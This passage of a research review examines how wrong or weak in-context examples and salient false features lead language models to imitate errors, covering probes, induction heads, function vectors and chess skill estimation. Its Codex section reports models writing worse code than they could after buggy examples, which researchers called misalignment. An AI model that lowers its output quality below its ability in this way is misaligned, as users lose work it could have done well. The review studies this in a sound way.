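| None | – | – | 38% |
| 8 from the model itself | 4 | 8 | 10% |
| 8 from a person who always trusts the professor | 4 | 8 | 10% |
| 8 gold labels | 8 | 4 | 90% |
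| 20 from a person who is right 70% of the time, with random errors | 14 | 10 | 90% |

Twenty labels with random errors are as useful here as eight gold ones, because random errors don't favour the professor. But a person who trusts the professor produces the same labels as the model and only reinforces its mistake. Weak labels can correct the model's reliance on a salient false feature if the labeller's errors are unrelated to that feature. This is a prediction, since Canavan and colleagues did not test labels from people.

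The models also had to answer without reasoning first. A model that had worked out the answer, 25, could have compared it with both responses, and the professor might then have mattered less. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so newer models may not show losses of the same size.

### When the prompt names the right feature

The professor's opinion was added artificially, but political statements have distracting features of their own. Canavan and colleagues used LIAR, a set of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for each statement's accuracy and political leaning. When they asked in the prompt whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy, as they should. When they asked instead whether it was factually correct, the answers still matched leaning better for every method except one group of probes.

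Salience may not be the whole explanation. An 8-billion-parameter model probably hasn't learned whether many of these statements are true, and without that knowledge its answers may depend on leaning alone. On GSM8K, by contrast, the researchers could compare results on the same problems with and without the professor, so lack of knowledge can't explain the drop.

They ran a similar test on Civil Comments, a set of news-site comments, each of which can be toxic, sexually explicit, both or neither. When they asked about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better.

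The exception shows that a prompt can direct a model to the less salient of two features, even without correct labels. The question's wording probably gave explicitness a slight advantage, which bootstrapping then increased. On LIAR, the same method with an equally clear question followed political leaning. These two outcomes are hard to tell apart without gold labels, because both produce labels that are consistent with each other.

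### Misconceptions that people share

A misconception that all the labellers share is part of the labels, so a user can't delete it the way they could delete a sentence about a professor from the prompt. Such errors are predictable, so with enough examples the model should start to imitate them. Asking more people for labels doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,500 prompts whose examples consistently follow a false theory. Of the 700 theories, 200 were based on real pseudoscience from the internet and the rest were made up in the same style. In one prompt, a user presents a law of "motion force", in which force is mass times final velocity divided by time, and gives three worked examples. The user then asks for the actual average net force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds. Physics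 gives 4 × (18 − 12) / 3, or 8 newtons, while the user's law gives 4 × 18 / 3, or 24.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real answer in 55% of the responses that matched one of these two kinds of answer. The other five models from 2026 ranged from 45% for Kimi K3 to 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Li and colleagues do not say whether the models reasoned before answering.

A model may sometimes have answered 24 to go along with the user's definition, without treating it as physics. But the examples influenced the answers more than the user's claims did. When Li and colleagues removed the examples from prompts for Qwen3 base models, the rate of real answers rose by 30 points on average, compared with 7.5 points when they removed only the statement of the theory.

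Larger Qwen3 models did slightly worse. Accuracy on an ordinary test of in-context learning rose from 45% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 72% for the 14-billion-parameter one, while the rate of real answers fell from 28% to 24%. Symbol tuning, which trains models to rely on the examples, lowered the larger model's rate to 8%. Li and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of prompts in which the rule behind the examples did or did not apply to the question. This raised the rate to 37%, but the model still followed the false theory most of the time.

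### Unbalanced sets and unanswerable questions

Benchmarks usually contain similar numbers of right and wrong answers, but people who need a model to find rare faults will have mostly sound examples. This imbalance could be a problem for bootstrapping. Shrivastava and colleagues labeled half of the examples in their first prompts "False". If 99% of the solutions were correct, nearly all of the "False" labels would be wrong.

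Before training a probe, researchers subtract the average activation of all the "yes" versions from the activation of each "yes" version, and do the same for the "no" versions. If every solution in the training set is wrong, every "yes" is false and every "no" is true. The subtraction should then also remove the difference between true and false, which makes this case difficult for probes.

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%, and most unsupervised methods did surprisingly well. CCS probes trained only on wrong solutions did at least as well as probes trained on a balanced set, while those trained only on correct solutions did clearly worse. The argument about averages predicts a loss in both cases, so it explains only the second result.

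The measure of success, AUROC, was also forgiving. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A method that labelled every solution "True" could still have a perfect AUROC if it gave the correct ones higher scores. Anyone using the method in practice would also have to choose a cutoff score for "True", which is harder without knowing how many solutions are correct.

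For questions without a right answer, the researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. They used Llama 3.1 70B and wanted high scores for correct solutions, low scores for wrong ones and intermediate scores for opinions. To check this, they calculated

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

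where Var(G) and μ_G are the variance and mean of the scores on GSM8K, and Var(P) and μ_P are those of the scores on the political opinions. The result is 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and approaches 1 if the opinions all score close to the GSM8K mean.

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 0.6. If the two means were equal, a value of 0.6 would mean the scores for opinions were spread about 82% as widely as those for maths. The methods were therefore nearly as confident about opinions as about arithmetic, or had learned to tell the two kinds of item apart. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that bootstrapped prompting ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers correct.

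Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with politics was unrealistic and made it easy for some methods to separate the two. A more realistic set might contain research questions, only some of which the model can answer. In the prompts with gold labels, the researchers labelled the opinions "indeterminate". People writing weak demonstrations could use the same label, but only if they could recognise the questions the model can't answer.

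### Attempts to fix the failures

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies for probes. One combined 128 or 256 probes in the hope that some of them tracked the truth. The other used correct labels for an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, either to weight the probes in a combination or to help train a single probe. Some of these methods did better than the originals, but none did so reliably. Only a combination of probes based on the directions in which activations varied most avoided political leaning on LIAR, and it didn't help on Civil Comments.

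Each remedy has a likely weakness. Combining probes by majority vote fails if most of the probes track the same false feature. Labels for number comparisons can't teach a probe to ignore professors or politics, because neither appears in the easy task. To teach that, the easy examples would have to include cases where the false feature points to the wrong answer, such as a simple sum that a professor gets wrong.

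Si and colleagues tried something similar with prompts. They replaced half of their 16 ambiguous examples with ones that fitted only the intended rule. When that rule was the one they had added as a distraction, the instruction-tuned GPT-3 followed it on 30.5% of the test items with the original examples and on about 52% with the mixed set. An instruction naming the rule raised the figure to about 55%, and a short explanation after each example raised it to about 64%. The new examples also helped the base model, but the instruction didn't.

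None of these changes worked consistently when the model had a strong preference. On reviews, the instruction-tuned model still sorted by opinion when told to sort by punctuation, and it did the same in a separate test with clear examples. All of these changes also require the prompt writer to know which false feature to guard against, and Canavan and colleagues expect that people will sometimes be unable to detect it.

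## Measurements inside the network

When a model's answers don't show which feature of the examples it is following, researchers can study the computation that produced them. A transformer processes a prompt in a series of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds to these numbers, and their final values determine the probabilities for the next token. Attention heads are the only components that move information between tokens, so a wrong label can influence a later answer only through them. Researchers can record what a head does, switch it off, or replace its output with one recorded on another prompt.

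### Induction heads

Suppose a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and stops there. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers make "sat" a likely next word:

1. At every token, the head in the earlier layer copies in information about the token before it. The position of "sat" now records that "cat" came just before.
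2. At the last word, "cat", the head in the later layer gives most of its attention to positions that record a preceding "cat", which leads it to "sat".
3. The later head then raises the probability of the word it has found.

The later head is an induction head. The procedure works for any tokens, so researchers identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence twice and checking which heads help it predict the repeat.

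This kind of copying can also cause errors. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before Mrs Potter appears. Once induction heads had formed during training, the model became worse at predicting "Potter" because it predicted "Dursley" again.

Some induction heads also match items that are similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues tested one head in a model with 13 billion parameters. Each line of the prompt paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number that depended on the combination of categories. When the model had to predict the number, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines with the same combination. In the film-review prompt, such a head could find an earlier review that resembles the new one and copy its label, whether or not that label was right. The one-layer construction by von Oswald and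 colleagues has much the same effect, because each example contributes its label in proportion to how well its input matches the new one.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. Across 34 transformers, the heads formed early in training, during the same short period in which the models became much better at using earlier text. In small models, switching the heads off removed much of this ability. The evidence for large models was only correlational. The study measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which differs from accuracy on a task with a few examples.

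### A task as a vector

An induction head needs something in the prompt to copy. A model that answers better than its examples must be getting something else from them, such as which task to do. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a compact form of this information, which they extracted in four steps:

1. Give the model many prompts with correct examples of one task, such as naming a word's opposite. Record each head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts.
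2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the pairs no longer show the task. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. For GPT-J, the group kept 10 of 448.
4. Add up the average outputs of these heads for one task. The sum is the task's function vector.

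They then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation into French. It covers only items the model gets right with ten correct examples, so 100% would mean the vector fully replaced the examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
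|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

A function vector can't contain the answer to a new question, because it is an average over prompts about other words. It must indicate the task, and the rest of the network supplies the answer from what it learned in training. This matches the division in the Bayesian formula between the probability of a task and the answer given that task. Adding the vector in the late layers had little effect, which also suggests that later layers must carry out the task. The vector worked in ordinary sentences too. When a prompt introduced a word and broke off before saying what it meant, GPT-J gave the word's opposite 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55% of the time with it.

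With the vector, accuracy was higher when the prompt contained shuffled examples than when it contained none, presumably because even shuffled examples show the format.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson described similar "task vectors" in the same year. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that both extraction methods capture similar information in newer models, although function vectors failed to make the Gemma 3 models do a task without examples. Finding the heads also takes less computation now, because the method in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) needs one run per prompt and no shuffled prompts.

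These vectors do not reproduce everything that examples do. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) studied sentences such as "I gave her a book" and "I gave a book to her". After reading one of these structures, a language model becomes more likely to use it again, and the shift is larger when the structure is unusual for the verb. Adding vectors taken from such sentences to a new prompt moved Llama 2 13B towards the right structure, but the shift was no longer larger for surprising sentences. The vectors contained information about how surprising each sentence had been, but the model did not use it. A vector can therefore convey which task the examples point to without reproducing how strongly each example changes the model's predictions. This could matter a great deal with weak examples, because wrong labels are often the surprising ones.

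### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Induction heads and function vectors are two proposed explanations of how a model uses its examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In each model, they identified the 2% of heads that behaved most like induction heads and the 2% that contributed most to function vectors. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But most function-vector heads scored higher on the induction measure than about 90% of all heads.

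This similarity complicates the usual test, because switching off induction heads also switches off some heads that help carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test on each group while leaving the top heads of the other group on. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten correct examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, switching off induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as switching off random heads. Switching off function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two groups grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two groups had about the same effect.

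The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement with the earlier study. In models with more than about 345 million parameters, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads did more damage to a different measure, how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones.

In the training records of seven models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying may be a step towards the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

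Copying still matters when a model has no relevant knowledge. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic token sequences whose pattern they could learn only from the prompt. Without induction heads, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models did no better than chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than with them. Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, by contrast, mostly drew on familiar knowledge, such as the capitals of countries.

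A mechanism that transmits the task is more promising for weak demonstrations than one that copies answers from similar examples. But these experiments used correct examples to select and test the function-vector heads. If a labeller makes consistent mistakes, the same heads might transmit the labeller's mistaken version of the task.

### Copying the nearest example or applying the rule

A correct answer usually doesn't show whether a model copied or inferred. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which copying and inferring give different answers. One prompt defines four endings for made-up words. A small dap is "dap-il", a big trum is "trum-or", one fen is "fen-um", and many pabs are "pab-nak". Three further examples combine two endings. One small gib is "gib-il-um", many small voks are "vok-il-nak", and one big zud is "zud-or-um". The prompt then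 asks for the word for many big wugs.

The definitions give "-or" for big and "-nak" for many, so the answer is "wug-or-nak". But no example has shown that combination. The closest one that shares the word "big" is "zud-or-um", and copying its endings gives "wug-or-um". Every prompt uses new words and endings, so nothing from training can supply the answer. The researchers measured

P(copy) = p(copied form) / [p(copied form) + p(correct form)]

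P(copy) was at least 0.7 in six of 17 models, 0.3 or less in eight, and between those values in three. The table lists some of these models, with the share of prompts on which the correct form was the most probable of four combinations and the share on which the model wrote it unaided.

| Model | P(copy) | Correct form most probable | Correct form written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.86 | 1% | 0% |
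| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.75 | 5% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.49 | 17% | 4% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% |

Whether a model mostly copied or mostly applied the rule probably depended more on the amount and kind of training than on the number of parameters. Pythia 12B mostly copied, while Qwen3 1.7B, about a seventh of its size, mostly applied the rule. The Pythia models are older and were trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Size did matter among models trained in similar ways, since P(copy) fell steadily from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest.

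To find out which part of the prompt controlled the answer, Yang and colleagues blocked attention from the answer position to selected words. In Pythia 2.8B, blocking the "-um" of the closest example raised the average log odds of the correct form against the copied one from −2.1 to 2.6, so the model now preferred the correct form. In Qwen3 8B, blocking the word "many" in the question lowered the log odds from 8.9 to −1.5. The closest example therefore had more control in Pythia, which copied, and the question had more control in Qwen, which applied the rule.

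The group then repeated the measurements on copies of OLMo-2 7B saved at different stages of training.

| Stage reached by OLMo-2 7B | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Uses the ending for size correctly on its own in 70% of cases | 76 billion |
| Uses the ending for number correctly on its own in 70% of cases | 338 billion |
| Question affects the answer more than the closest example does | 336 to 630 billion |
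| Correct form is the most probable more often than chance | about 1.5 trillion, or 1.8 trillion on new prompts |
| Writes the correct form on 15% of prompts | 3.6 trillion |

For hundreds of billions of tokens, the model's answers depended more on the question than on the nearest example, but its accuracy was still below chance, so the change would not have been visible from its answers alone.

The order was not always the same. Of the 17 training runs the researchers followed, seven ended with above-chance accuracy. OLMo-2 7B, OLMo-3 7B and Comma, a model from another developer, met every test for the order described above. In an older OLMo run, the question gained lasting control only after accuracy had begun to rise. When the researchers replaced word endings with arbitrary codes, both changes happened at about the same time in OLMo-2 7B.

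They also tried to create the skill in models that copied. During further training of a 360-million-parameter model, they penalised the attention that ten copying heads gave to the closest ending until that attention was near zero. The model still never wrote the correct form. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they instead replaced 3% of the training text with documents that defined endings and then used them in new combinations. This raised the share of correct forms from near zero to near 100%. Stopping a model from copying therefore helps only if the model has another way to reach the answer.

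All the examples in this task were correct, and the errors came from copying the answer from an example with a similar but different question. Gao and colleagues observed similar behaviour in Llama 2 7B, which answered a question about living things with the answer from a nearly identical example.

### The layers where wrong labels take effect

A model that can do a task without examples, but answers wrongly after reading wrong labels, may still compute the right answer in an intermediate layer. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) tests this with the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to the residual stream after an intermediate layer. This gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

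The experiments used 14 text-classification datasets and 11 models, including GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. In the prompts with wrong labels, each category had another category's label, and this assignment stayed the same throughout the prompt. On datasets with more than two categories, GPT-J increasingly chose the specific wrong label that the examples assigned, so it was imitating them, not merely confused.

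In the early layers, the predictions were about equally accurate with correct and wrong labels. Their accuracy diverged at what the researchers call a critical layer, around layer 13 or 14 of 28 for GPT-J on nearly all the datasets. After that point, accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with wrong ones. The table compares average accuracy for the full models with accuracy when the researchers switched off the later layers.

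| Model | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, late layers off | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J clearly improved. In that model, switching off just the late attention heads helped as much as switching off the entire late layers, so the heads must have been bringing in the wrong labels.

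To identify the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues used an artificial dataset of vegetables, sports and animals. One prompt labelled all the vegetables "sport". When the model reached a new vegetable, "beet", certain late heads gave most of their attention to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", then raised the probability of "sport". The researchers call these false induction heads. They scored each head by

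score = attention to labels of the same category − (attention to labels of other categories) / (number of labels − 1)

Switching off the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and wrong labels by an average of 38.9% over the 14 datasets. It had little effect on accuracy when the labels were correct. Switching off five random heads barely reduced the gap. The effect of the highest-scoring heads extended well beyond the artificial dataset, but most of the gap remained without them.

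The researchers also tested prompts in which only half of the labels were wrong, which is closer to what a weak labeller would produce. With 40 examples, these prompts lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 12 points, compared with 28 points when every label was wrong. Removing the five heads helped less when half of the labels were wrong, reducing the drop in accuracy by about 15% on average. The drop shrank by 66% on a set of poems but grew by about 20% on a set of sentence pairs.

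In a control experiment on film reviews that used the labels "A" and "B" instead of "Positive" and "Negative", the early layers did no better than chance. Their accuracy with normal labels must therefore have depended on the familiar meanings of the words. Elicitation and imitation can apparently occur within a single run of a network, with middle layers favouring the answer the model would give from its own knowledge and later layers shifting the prediction towards the labels in the prompt.

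Imitation may build on the model's own answer. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high. The models handled the task in two steps, with the second using the result of the first, and the paper compares this with what happens after false examples. A model could copy a literal-minded labeller in the same way, first recognising that a review is sarcastic and then giving the label this labeller would give. If so, a model that understands sarcasm better would also be better at imitating someone who misses it.

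### One wrong example among several

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) corrupted one example at a time. In one task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model must work out which. One prompt contains the examples 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, followed by 6 ? 3 for the model to solve. Three examples fit addition and one fits subtraction, so the answer should be 9, but a model that follows the subtraction example will answer 3. The other task uses invented words for colours and objects. Models do badly on both tasks without examples, so they can't rely on what they already know.

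The experiments used two Qwen3 models and two Llama 3 models, with up to eight examples per prompt. One wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58 points in the arithmetic task. Accuracy fell even when the other seven examples were correct. The prompts told the models to think step by step, so they had a chance to reason.

In the arithmetic task, the errors tended to follow the wrong example. When corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3 4B used the rule from the wrong example 81% of the time, and Llama 3.2 3B did so 71% of the time. If the errors had been split evenly between the two wrong operations, the figure would have been about 50%.

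The models in this experiment gave the single wrong example far more influence than a Bayesian reader would have. Suppose, for illustration, that an example fits the true operation with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Seven examples of addition and one of subtraction then favour addition by 8⁶ to 1, or about 262,000 to 1. With three examples of addition and one of subtraction, the odds are still 64 to 1.

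To see how both rules developed inside the models, Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes to detect whether an operation appeared anywhere in the examples. With one corrupted example, the probes detected both the correct and the wrong operation from the early and middle layers onwards. This is weaker evidence of competing rules than it seems, because the probes were trained to detect an operation even if only one example used it. The logit lens is more informative about the answer itself. In the last layer of one model, the correct operation had a probability of 0.53 when all the examples were correct. With one corrupted example, that probability fell to 0.39, and the probability of the wrong operation rose from zero to 0.22.

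The researchers then identified two groups of heads. Vulnerability heads, mostly in early and middle layers, attend strongly to examples in certain positions, and their output changes sharply when one of those examples is wrong. Susceptible heads, mostly in late layers, normally support the correct operation over the wrong one, but this support drops more than in other heads when one example is corrupted. The researchers tried masking 5, 8 or 10 heads, and the table shows how much accuracy on corrupted arithmetic prompts rose with whichever number worked best.

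| Model | Vulnerability heads masked | Susceptible heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +8.5% | +10.3% | −0.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | +1.9% | +1.9% | −0.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11.1% | +4.3% | −0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.6% | +2.0% | −0.9% |

The paper's headline gain of over 10% refers only to its two best results. The percentages are relative, so a gain of 11.1% would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 67%. Masking either group of heads raised accuracy by less than 2% in Qwen3 4B, the model that adopted the wrong rule in 81% of its new errors. The heads contribute to the problem, since masking random heads lowered accuracy, but in some models they account for only a small part of it.

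Susceptible heads may be fairly general across tasks. In Qwen3 4B, the two tasks shared 10 of their top 20 susceptible heads, compared with 4 of their top 20 vulnerability heads. Masking the ten susceptible heads that mattered most for the invented-word task improved performance on corrupted arithmetic by 3.8% on average.

The losses here may be larger than a weak labeller would cause on a familiar task such as sorting reviews, because the models had to learn the rule from the examples. Task learning therefore seems more fragile than task recognition. When a model has to learn an unfamiliar convention from its examples, one careless example can matter even if all the others are right.

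### Weighing evidence or copying patterns

The large effect of a single wrong example seems easier to explain by copying than by weighing evidence. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tested the two explanations on a problem with a hidden structure. They arranged 16 unrelated nouns either in a four-by-four grid or in a ring, then wrote out long random walks that moved from each word to one of its neighbours. Llama 3.1 8B had to predict the next word, which it could do by working out the layout or by remembering which words had followed the current one.

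An earlier study of such walks found that the model's activations came to resemble the layout of the grid. According to Kowalyshyn and colleagues, Arditi then argued in 2026 that induction heads could explain this even if the model had not learned the overall layout. To distinguish between the explanations, Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed walks from the grid and the ring in one prompt, in blocks of 100 tokens.

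When half of the text came from each layout, both layouts were visible in the activations at once, in separate directions. The researchers argue that a model that only counted transitions would have produced a single blend. Their numerical measure supports this less well. It falls when neighbouring words have more similar activations, but it rose from 0.785 with little text to 0.828 with 1,400 tokens.

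They also fitted a curve for the log odds of each layout, similar to the one Bigelow and colleagues used for personas. The model needed more text to commit to the grid, which has 24 links, than to the ring, which has 16. The group interprets this as a preference for simpler structures, which one would expect if the model were weighing hypotheses. But a model that only copied transitions would also need more text to cover all 24 links, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

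In a more direct test, the researchers took a grid prompt and a ring prompt that ended in the same word. They copied the activations at the last token of the grid prompt into the run on the ring prompt. When they did this in a late layer, the model's preference switched almost completely to the word's neighbours in the grid, including some that had never followed it in the ring prompt. The information about the layout therefore affects the answer. However, the grid prompt had presumably shown those neighbours following the word, so the transferred activations could contain predictions that the model had made by copying from that prompt.

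For this reason, another test used the average difference between grid and ring activations, which doesn't come from any one prompt. Adding this vector to new ring prompts moved the model's preference about 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors had almost no effect. But the vector was much less effective at making the model predict particular links that the ring prompt had not shown. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model represents the overall structure, copies local transitions, and combines the two before answering.

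A model that uses both mechanisms could start repeating a labeller's errors for either of two reasons. It might infer what kind of reader wrote the labels, or attention heads in late layers might copy the label from a similar review without the model making that inference. If switching off those heads removed the errors, local copying would be the likely cause.

### Tracing a weak model's errors

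None of these experiments used examples written by a weaker model. Halawi and colleagues argue that their consistently wrong labels resemble real mistakes because people often err systematically, as an inexperienced programmer might by always using the wrong name for a method. But a weak model makes errors on the items that are hard for it rather than across a whole category. To copy the literal-minded labeller's errors, a false induction head would have to link a new sarcastic review to earlier sarcastic ones, which is a finer distinction than the one between vegetables and sports.

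The same methods could test whether a stronger model copies a weak model's errors even when it can compute the right answer. Researchers could put the weak model's labelled examples in the stronger model's prompt and apply the logit lens to new items that the weak model gets wrong. If the right answer led in the middle layers and lost its lead later, the stronger model would have computed it and then overridden it. Running the same items without examples would show which errors the stronger model makes anyway. Researchers could also extract a function vector from the weak examples and add it to the stronger model's activations on a prompt without examples. If this produced the weak model's specific mistakes, the vector would contain more than the intended task.

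This would be harder with written solutions. The tests with wrong labels mostly measure the prediction of one short answer, while a solution has hundreds of tokens and an error can occur at any of them. Most of the models studied also have fewer than 20 billion parameters, though the work on function vectors includes Llama 2 70B. Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of the leading commercial models.

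Switching off heads gives an incomplete account even in small models. Olsson and colleagues point out that the test can miss a head's importance when another head does similar work. Halawi and colleagues warn that setting a head's output to zero can also disturb the rest of the network and lower accuracy for unrelated reasons. In the made-up-word task, Yang and colleagues selected the five heads that most favoured each answer. In every model, these sets explained less than half of the effect of blocking attention to the corresponding words. The influence of an example seems to be spread over many components, so a developer probably can't stop a model from copying errors by removing a few heads.

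## When examples set the quality, style or character of the answer

A model that has picked up a labeller's failure to notice sarcasm repeats one kind of mistake. Weak examples could also lower the quality of everything the model writes. Careless writers usually stay careless from one paragraph to the next, so a good text predictor should estimate the writer's skill and continue at that level. It should do the same with the writer's style and character.

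In the Bayesian formula, the hypotheses k would then describe authors as well as tasks, as one of them did for the literal-minded labeller. Suppose a model can write code like a careful programmer, who gets 90% of functions right, or like a careless one, who gets 40% right (the numbers here are invented). Without examples, it puts 80% of its weight on the careful programmer, so 80% of its functions are correct. Each faulty function in the prompt favours the careless programmer by 6 to 1. After three of them, the odds are 54 to 1 that the programmer is careless, and only 41% of the model's own functions are correct. After three correct functions instead, 89% would be. The faulty functions needn't resemble the one the model has to write, because they matter only as evidence about the programmer.

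Buggy code in the prompt can't lower a less capable model's accuracy as much. If its functions are correct 20% of the time when it writes like a careful programmer and 10% when it writes like a careless one, a change in its estimate of which kind wrote the code can lower its accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. It may also fail to recognise the bugs, in which case they give it no evidence about who wrote them.

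### Estimating a chess player's skill

Chess allows a clean test of this idea because players have ratings. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small transformers, with 25 and 50 million parameters, on 16 million games that people played online. The models received only the list of moves and learned to predict the next character.

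Linear probes on the larger model's activations distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. Probes on a network with random weights reached 69.3%, so nearly half of the improvement over guessing did not depend on training the network, but the trained model clearly represented skill better. The skill probes were most accurate in the last layer, whereas the probes for the position of the pieces peaked earlier. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the position and some candidate moves while it estimates the players' skill, and that this estimate then influences its move.

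To test whether the estimate affected play, he averaged the activations between turns 25 and 35 of 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for weak players, and took the difference as a skill vector. Adding this vector to the activations raises the model's estimate, and subtracting it lowers the estimate. The models then played 5,000 games in each condition against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, which has a rating of roughly 1300. The table shows their win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

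| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Estimate raised | Estimate lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

From the normal starting position, lowering the estimate made the larger model lose most of its games, although over 98% of its moves were still legal. Raising the estimate helped only slightly. Karvonen attributes the small gain to the models already playing about as well as they could, since the average player in the training games was rated 1690, above the level the models could reach.

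The games that began with 20 random moves are closer to a prompt full of weak demonstrations. Random moves look like those of very poor players, and the probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. The larger model won 16.7% of them by default and 43.2% when its skill estimate was raised, so it could play much better from these positions than it normally did. The increase accounts for half of the gap between 16.7% and its win rate in ordinary games. The rest may be due to the positions, which are unlike those in ordinary games.

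These models were trained only on chess, where a single rating captures most of a player's ability. Skill at writing code or sorting reviews has more dimensions, and a large language model could treat a writer as good at one thing and bad at another.

### Buggy examples and worse code

OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a family of GPT models fine-tuned on code from GitHub, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with tests that check the answers. For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug. They then ran the Codex models on 158 problems, each preceded by three other problems with either correct or buggy solutions.

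The buggy solutions ran without errors but gave wrong answers in some cases. One function was supposed to list the planets between two given planets. It worked if the planet closer to the Sun came first, but returned nothing for Earth and Mercury, in that order. Other typical bugs were counting one step too far and mistyping a single character.

Codex solved fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy examples. In the invented case above, a more capable model also has more to lose. A weak demonstrator could therefore get better code from a larger model while leaving more of its ability unused.

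The paper's other comparisons fit the same account. Codex did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so examples could raise the quality of its code as well as lower it. A comment telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

The researchers doubted that Codex did worse much because the buggy prompts were unusual, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug. They called the behaviour misalignment because Codex could write better code and could probably learn to detect when a user wanted it. But pass rates alone don't show whether Codex made more errors in general or repeated particular ones, such as counting one step too far.

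### Copying a flaw or matching a standard

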